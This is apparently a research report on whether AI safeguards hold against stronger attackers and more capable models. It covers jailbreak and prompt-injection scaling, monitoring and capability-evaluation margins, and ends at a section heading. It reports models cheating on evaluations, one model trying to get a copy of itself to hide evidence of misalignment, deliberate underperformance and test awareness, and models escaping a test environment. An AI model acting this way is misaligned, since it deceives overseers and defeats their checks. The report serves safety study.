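An example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose testers get answers to 2% of a set of harmful requests in 10 hours and 4% in 40 hours. The developer wants to know what percentage an attacker could get answered in 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Increasing the effort from 10 hours to 40 doubled the success rate from 2% to 4%. If every further fourfold increase doubles it again, success follows a power law, 2% × (t/10)^0.5, where t is the number of hours. If each one instead adds two percentage points, success follows a logarithmic curve, 2% + 2% × log₄(t/10).

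| Hours of effort | Power law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 40 | 4% | 4% |
| 160 | 8% | 6% |
| 640 | 16% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 11% |

Both curves fit the two results perfectly, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. If the developer can tolerate a success rate of up to 10%, the safeguard's range ends at 250 hours on the power law and 2,560 hours on the logarithmic curve. A developer that chooses the logarithmic curve therefore gets a range about ten times as wide from the same test.

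Neither curve allows for the sudden jump that a universal jailbreak would cause.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

The clearest evidence against extrapolating from weak tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attacker with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who adapted to each defence and had far more resources. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and for one defence the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

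*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that browse the web. Adaptive attacks compromised two kinds of agent about 92% of the time on average. Attack success rose most against defences that had looked strong. Against SnapGuard, for example, the success rate on one agent rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. This is partly because a low rate has more room to rise, but it also means that a good score on the easier test did little to predict the result on the harder one.

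A developer can't use these retests to decide how wide a margin to leave. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and say they did not study how hard it was to break. A defence that fell to an attacker with a large budget might have withstood one with a tenth of that budget. The results show that a fixed list of attacks can't stand in for an adaptive attacker, but they cover at most two levels of attacker effort for any defence.

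*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive AI attacker on nine defence set-ups protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. There is more reason to expect this result to hold against a stronger attacker than results for other defences, because better persuasion has no effect on ordinary code. A stronger attacker might still get the model to reveal the secret in a form the code does not recognise. Code that spots a known secret is also much easier to write than code that spots dangerous advice about chemistry.

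### Success against the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's strength more systematically by using AI models as attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, covering 29 target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to make its target comply with each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the result of the best of four attack types.

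They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the attacker's score and the target's. To calculate the gap, δ, they converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. The median curve was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

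where p is the success rate. An attacker and target with equal scores give a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 73% and the target 50%, the rate is about 72%. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 7.5%.

The strongest argument for fitting a trend is that a curve from one family of models also predicted results for leading closed models that the researchers had left out of the fit. But all of those models were more capable than every attacker in the study, so the successful forecasts were about stronger targets. A developer setting a margin needs forecasts about stronger attackers.

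The curve is also least informative where safeguards look best. At gaps below −3.5, the median formula gives a success rate of about 0.1% or less, while Panfilov and colleagues report only that rates there did not exceed 20%. That difference matters greatly for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test on newer models, run at Google DeepMind. In each of 100 scenarios, a team of AI agents tried up to 320 times to make a target model take one action unrelated to its task. The table shows how often four targets resisted the first 150 attempts, and lists the attackers in order of general capability.

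| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The bottom row shows how a trend can mislead. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three weaker attackers every time, so a curve through those results would have been flat at 100% resistance. But the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 once it had used its full budget. If attack success follows an S-shaped curve, a developer can't tell from a long run of perfect results how much stronger an attacker must be before it starts to succeed.

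The gains were uneven for the other targets too. Averaged over all seven models that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, resistance was 42% against each of the two weakest attackers, 39% against the third and 23% against Argon. The researchers had switched off protections outside the Gemini models, so resistance may be higher in the complete products, but that doesn't make the trend any smoother.

Oversight of one model by another shows similar variation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which a monitor tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. From the fitted results, they calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for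 a chain of intermediate monitors. The calculated success rates were 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape.

The same gap in general ability can therefore give a monitor a one-in-two or a one-in-ten chance of success, depending on the game. In the coding game, extra capability helped the attacker more than the monitor, while in debate it helped the judge and made little difference to the debaters. Engels and colleagues also expect performance in each game to level off at both ends of the capability range, where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays as well as possible. A developer that tested only in one of these flat ranges would not know at what capability level performance starts to change.

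### Forecasts for more attempts

Extrapolation is more reliable when only the number of attempts changes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that an attacker would get answered within 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

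One way to predict how a safety measure will hold up against an attacker who makes more attempts is to assume that some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and that the share still unanswered after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^−α. The exponent α is estimated from the first 100 attempts. If 60% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will be unanswered after 1,000 (0.6 × 10^−0.3). The exponent differs between attacks, so their ranking can change as the number of attempts grows. In one comparison, the attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth.

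*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses 900 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 queries is to produce harmful output. For misuse, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful for spotting a problem before release, but the true figure behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and one forecast in seven was further off. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the queries after release resemble those in the test.

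Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a real example similar to the two invented curves. He fitted several formulas to the results of up to 100 attempts per request on small open models, then checked them against results from 10,000 attempts. On one model, his formula and that of Feng and colleagues were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, then diverged. Beyond the fitted range, his formula misjudged the share of unanswered requests by a factor of about 1.2, and Feng and colleagues' formula by a factor of 1.7. A plain power law was off by up to a factor of 20, depending on how the answers were graded. He argues that power laws fail because the exponent changes as attempts accumulate.

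How quickly successes accumulate with more attempts also depends on the attack. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), most successes came early and further attempts soon added little, particularly against smaller models. Kurakin and colleagues saw no such levelling off against Gemini 4 Argon. Their strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in another 21 within the next 170. A developer that relied on the *ContextualJailbreak* pattern would have predicted far fewer successes after the first 150 attempts.

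These results can justify a modest margin in the number of attempts, perhaps tenfold, for a fixed type of attack on an unchanged safeguard. They don't support a margin against attackers who change their methods.

### Why one scale of strength is not enough

A margin also has to be measured on some scale. Panfilov and colleagues found that a general benchmark predicts attacking ability quite well, but its social science sections predict it better than its science and mathematics sections. They suggest that persuasion and psychological insight may matter in attacks. Four early Llama models were much more robust as targets than their benchmark scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

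Training can also make a model better at attacking than its general ability would suggest. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-5.5, called GPT-Red, to attack other models. On ten tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but the ordinary model stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red continued to make progress. A developer that ranked attackers by the model they started from would have rated the two as equally capable.

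Whether people or automated attackers are stronger also varies between studies. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of defences in 2025, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. In 2026, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had in scenarios from a public contest. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

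Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. Kurakin and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But those were old attacks replayed on new models, and the automated attacker still succeeded. A developer that saw only the human results would have overestimated its safety margin.

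A result depends on the attacker's access as well as its skill. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the target's written reasoning, Argon's resistance to its attacks fell from 100% to 92%. The attacker had more information about why its attempts were failing, but was no more capable than before.

Even a measurement in expert hours applies only to a particular model and kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain malicious requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. However, in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates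 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Against an attacker with such a tool, the hours an expert once needed no longer measure the safeguard's strength well.

### When one attacker's discovery reaches everyone

All these curves treat attackers as working separately, but a published jailbreak lets novices get an expert's result without the expert's skill. Slow progress beforehand does not predict such a jump, just as it did not predict the sudden break of the SIKE encryption scheme.

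Kurakin and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. They gave some attackers a library of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 9% of scenarios without the library and 27% with it when the target was the same model. Argon, a stronger attacker, succeeded in 65% without the library and 66% with it. The library therefore closed about a third of the gap between the two attackers.

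Argon gained much more from its own discoveries. Its success rate rose to 95% when it could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios. A test in which every attacker starts from nothing can therefore understate what strong attackers achieve over a long campaign and what weak ones achieve with help.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine target models and found that attacks tailored to one often failed against others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The damage then depends on how widely the method works and how long it circulates before the fix.

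Novices can copy published jailbreaks, which weakens the rule of hiring testers stronger than the real adversary. The testers would have to outperform whoever might publish a jailbreak, not just the novices who would copy it. A developer worried about novices should also test against experts, then give the experts' successful methods to novices and time how long the novices take to use them.

### What data would settle the dispute

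To test extrapolation fairly, researchers would keep one safeguard unchanged and attack it at five or more levels of strength. They would fit curves to the results from the weaker attackers, publish a forecast for the strongest, and only then run that trial. They would need to vary skill, time, access and shared knowledge separately, because a curve that predicts the effect of extra hours may not predict the effect of extra skill.

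The tests would also have to be large enough to tell the two curves apart. In the invented example, the curves predict 8% and 6% at 160 hours, and researchers would need about 1,200 independent requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 640 hours, where the predictions are 16% and 8%, about 110 would be enough. Real tests would need more requests, because one jailbreak often unlocks many at once. Long trials are expensive, but they separate the curves much more efficiently than large, short ones.

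One successful forecast would prove little. If developers published 20 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 18 of the results should fall inside their ranges. If the forecasts were that accurate even when attackers used new methods, developers would have good grounds for claiming that a measure holds beyond the attacks they had tested. If the misses were mostly for new methods, a trend would justify claiming a margin only against more of the same attack.

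For some safeguards, developers may not need to predict whether a result will hold against a stronger attacker, because they can adjust the safeguard during use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker models oversaw a stronger one, and the system changed how cautious it was after each observed outcome. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% in a coding test and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. The method's guarantee assumes that the overseer learns promptly and accurately whether each action did harm. That is plausible for faulty code, which a developer can test, but a developer can't calibrate a safeguard against biological weapons by allowing some violations and observing the harm.

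## Whether developers can tell that a model is nearing the limit

Knowing the range over which a safety measure works is of little use if the developer can't tell where its current model stands relative to the limit. Suppose a company's monitoring works for models that can do up to a week of skilled work on their own. If a model can do two weeks of work but the company's tests show only three days, the company will go on relying on monitoring that no longer works. To get a warning in time, it has to test often, measure accurately and leave enough margin below the limit to respond.

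### Alert levels and testing schedules

An alert level is a test result below the capability threshold at which the developer starts preparing stronger safeguards. For example, if the threshold is the ability to do 40-hour tasks, the alert level might be 20-hour tasks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert levels for its "early warning" tests to flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of testing.

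The first frameworks scheduled rounds of testing mainly by effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. That October, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months' worth of improvements.

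Anthropic's original safety buffer was large enough to cover a model's growth between tests. The alert was meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the alert could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. The scheme depended on this sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in 2024.

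Current rules rely more on the calendar and on the developer's judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The European Code of Practice requires companies to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, and lets them choose the trigger points for lighter tests in between. A fixed schedule catches improvements that take little extra computing, such as better software around a model. But how much a model can improve between reports depends on the speed of progress, which the developer has to estimate.

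### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known estimate uses the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a way to express a model's ability in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon usually takes much less than 16 hours to finish such a task.

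METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × ln(H/t)

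Here H is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

The success rate that matters depends on the danger. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. On the same curve, its 10% horizon is about 205 hours. A company deciding whether to leave research to the model may care most about the 80% figure, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only 10%. But retries help less than the curve suggests. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third.

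According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit to models since 2023 shows time horizons doubling about every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. This trend is more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

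Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted partly to models whose horizons were passing through the two-to-30-minute range may overstate how fast horizons will grow.

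### How large the margin must be

Suppose ability doubles every D months, the developer tests every I months, and it needs L months to put stronger safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level. By the next test, its ability has grown by a factor of 2^(I/D). The developer notices and starts work, and ability grows by another 2^(L/D) before the safeguards are ready. The threshold must therefore be above the alert level by a factor of at least

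2^((I + L)/D)

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months and takes one month to respond must allow for capability to double between a test and the end of its response. For a threshold of 40 hours, it could set its alert at 20 hours. A developer that tests every six months and takes two months to respond must allow for a fourfold increase, so it would need to set its alert at 10 hours.

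The table applies the formula to the measured doubling time and both ends of its interval. The last row shows the result if progress became twice as fast.

| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months, 1-month response | Tests every 6 months, 2-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 129 days | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 104 days | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 65 days | 3.7 | 13.7 |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so faster progress hurts developers that test rarely the most. A developer can also shorten its exposure by stopping training and restricting the model as soon as the alert comes. The model then gains little during the response, and the margin only has to cover the interval between tests. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and a developer should count that time as part of the response unless it also pauses during testing.

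The formula assumes that the test is accurate. If a test can understate ability by a factor of k, the margin has to be k times as wide, because the model may already be closer to the threshold by that factor. The same error shortens the developer's warning by D × log₂(k) months. At the current doubling time, a test that measures only half of a model's true horizon shortens the warning by about four months, which is longer than the interval between quarterly tests.

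### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows how capable they are. METR's time horizon suite has been approaching this point since early 2026. In its January update, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

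A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate. A developer that tests quarterly and responds within a month would need a margin of about 11, rather than 2, to allow for an error that large. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests the company used to detect dangerous ability in AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

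Cheating makes the longest tasks even harder to score. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how the evaluators treat such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
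|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24, which is 19 months of progress at the current doubling time. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and from the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. This was probably right, but evaluators can't use a trend to tell whether a model has departed from it. If they rely on the trend whenever a measurement fails, they are least likely to notice such a model, even though it is the kind they need to detect most.

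METR met the same problems when it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the results, puts the agents' time horizon at more than two days, where METR's suite was saturated, and reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, but METR published it 64 days later, on 19 May. On the current trend, time horizons would have grown by about 40% in that time.

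Evaluators can write harder tasks, but measuring the difficulty of each one takes a long time. Someone working 40 hours a week needs five weeks to do a 200-hour task, and one person's time gives only a rough estimate of its difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's staff then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the AI-designed tests was useful to the staff. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Grades like these can show that models are improving, but they don't give a doubling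 time that a developer could put into the margin formula.

Some critics think time horizons exaggerate how close models are to dangerous ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a developer that sets its alert by benchmark tasks will respond to automated research too early, which costs money but does not leave it unprotected. The objection is weaker for hacking. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so hacking is much more like the benchmark tasks than choosing a research direction is.

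### Ability that the tests do not bring out

Saturation leaves signs such as near-perfect scores and very wide intervals. Poor elicitation is harder to spot, because a model that needed a better prompt looks the same in the results as one that lacked the ability.

METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its software to each model on a small set of tasks before the main test, and by checking that the model had enough room to work. An outside evaluator has limited time for this work, while attackers and customers can keep looking for better methods as long as the model is available. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks.

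How much a model is allowed to write can also affect the result. In a note of 5 December, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR says this may be why OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text have broken from their earlier trend, while two broad capability indexes have not. If the hypothesis is correct, a test that gives every model the same short allowance will understate the capability of the models that benefit most from a longer one. Developers who forecast from different indicators could also disagree about how soon the next alert is due.

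A model might also underperform on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" added to its confidence. Reviewing written reasoning works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. Developers can also fine-tune a model on worked examples of the task, since a model that is hiding an ability may reveal it when training rewards success.

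GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR still found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. It would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, although better training could also explain the change. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

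A model can underperform selectively only if it recognises tests. This evaluation awareness was one reason Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of its 2025 sabotage assessment. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

A test of behaviour can miss much more harm if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful on one real task in a hundred. If it cannot recognise tests, a developer that runs 1,000 of them should expect about ten harmful cases and is almost certain to see at least one. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the developer should expect only one case and has a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999^1000). Running ten times as many tests would make up for this, but the developer would need to know the recognition rate to work out that number. Evaluators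 can estimate the rate from what the model writes about being tested, but their estimate will be too low if the model also recognises tests without mentioning it.

### Jumps between releases

The margin formula assumes smooth progress, but users and evaluators see progress only when a new model is released. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 over that period. The estimated horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, although the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include no growth.

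In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that quickly proved too low. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She had extrapolated from the long-run doubling time of slightly more than six months and adjusted the result upwards for signs of faster progress. By early March, with ten months to go, Opus 4.6 had reached half her median, and she considered the forecast much too conservative. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by the same reasoning would have put them in place too late.

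Anthropic judged the step to Claude Mythos Preview in April to be larger still, but METR's public measurements can't show how much larger. METR added an early version of the model to its page on the same day as the warning about results above 16 hours. When a model exceeds the top of the scale, evaluators can establish only a lower bound on its capability.

Evaluators can do a lighter check when a new model is only a small improvement on one they have already assessed. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating independently. Its time horizon was on trend at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and METR had previously concluded that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. This approach saves a good deal of work, but evaluators can't tell whether a new model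 is only a small improvement if their test is saturated.

Developers can break up a jump in capability by testing unfinished versions during training. If a finished model is eight times as capable as its predecessor, three evenly spaced checkpoints would divide the gain into four steps, each a factor of about 1.7 (8^0.25). The developer could stop at the first version above the alert level. This handles jumps from a larger training run, but not a sudden gain between two checkpoints or a gain from new software after release.

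### What developers use once the tests saturate

Anthropic judged whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level AI research mainly by surveying 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. Their opinions are useful because staff who use a model all day see it handle messy, unfamiliar work that no benchmark includes. But the sample was small. Even if 17% of Anthropic's staff thought the model could do it, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16). Staff also know that answering yes would create more work for the company, which could bias their answers.

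In the automated research section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a survey of model use to argue that the risk was very low. METR reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

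On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. That evidence was enough to assess the risk in retrospect, but a developer can't use the absence of such reports as a warning before release. METR therefore recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence that would serve as leading indicators.

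Surveys that ask for numbers can also be unreliable. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of a model reported working twice as fast at the median and more than three times as fast on average. The average can be that much higher only if a few people reported very large gains. One commenter didn't believe the figures, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

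Developers can measure how fast their models are improving. METR did so at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal performance data, compute budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

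Those numbers can be compared with Anthropic's threshold, which requires, among other things, that progress be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If the earlier speed is set at 1, the present speed is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied the speed by about 1.7. With the same share, the multiple is 2.1 if the present speed is 2.9, and less than 1.1 if it is 1.1. The central estimate is therefore below the threshold, but the range extends above it. METR's measurement was probably the most thorough that any outsider had made, but it could not establish whether Anthropic had reached its limit.

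Anthropic's public August report made the company's position look clearer than it was. It described the speed-up from AI as substantial but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, and a reader of the private version would have known to prepare.

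Faster research also shortens the warning a developer gets. If ability is growing at twice its former rate, the doubling time falls from 129 days to about 65, and a developer that tests every six months and takes two months to respond needs a nearly 14-fold margin instead of a 4-fold one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

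Another substitute is testing for covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to undermine oversight unnoticed. URIBurner reports that models in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* scored about 72% on a test of subversion, against about 90% for human experts, and that companies' monitors caught over 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. A high score on a subversion test is hard to fake, so it is a good warning, but a model could score low deliberately. Another release or two could close the 18-point gap between models and experts.

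Outside reviewers are most useful when they can run their own tests and see non-public data. Their access varies a lot. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests of its own. Its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI had to approve METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the review as robust formal oversight. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not take payment for this work but does accept access and computing credits.

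Even a reviewer with good access may be unable to pass on what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its study of research speed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help its competitors move faster, which is a legitimate concern. The public can read METR's conclusion but must trust its judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

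### How to find out whether warnings come in time

Developers could use dates they already have to check whether a warning came early enough. For each alert, a company would record when a test first crossed the alert level, when the stronger safeguards were working, and when later evidence showed that a model had reached the threshold. The warning was early enough if the safeguards were working before that evidence appeared. The result for OpenAI's Astra is mixed. OpenAI tightened its safeguards 25 days before it classified the model as Critical, which was in time for the public release. But staff had already been working with the model under weaker rules when the warning came.

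To estimate how far tests fall short, evaluators could retest old models with the best current methods. If a model that measured five hours at release now measures nine, the original test understated it by a factor of 1.8. After repeating this for a dozen models, a developer would have a typical value of k for its margin and an idea of the worst case. Retesting would miss any ability that current methods also fail to bring out. To look for such gaps, one team could train models to hide particular skills, and a second team could try to find those skills without knowing which models had them.

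A single company will have few warnings to learn from. Even if ten out of ten came in time, its process could still be late 26% of the time, because such a process has about a 5% chance of producing ten timely warnings in a row (0.74^10). Companies would therefore need to pool their records.

How developers should prepare would then depend on k. If tests rarely understated ability by more than a factor of two, quarterly testing with a fourfold margin would be enough at the current rate of progress. If tests often understated it by a factor of five or six, a developer would have to set its alert at about a tenth of the threshold. A model on trend would pass that level more than a year before reaching the threshold, so it would make more sense to start building the next set of safeguards immediately than to wait for an alert.

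## What happened when safeguards met conditions they were not tested for

In four cases that came to light in 2026, AI safeguards reached their limits and failed before the organisations using them stopped the problem. At OpenAI, models broke out of an isolated test environment. Some staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the worst of it. At Anthropic, models attacked real organisations from a test environment that had internet access by mistake, and in a separate case, filters against biological weapons missed a whole stream of traffic. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents misused internet access that testers had given them on purpose.

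### A model stronger than its test environment

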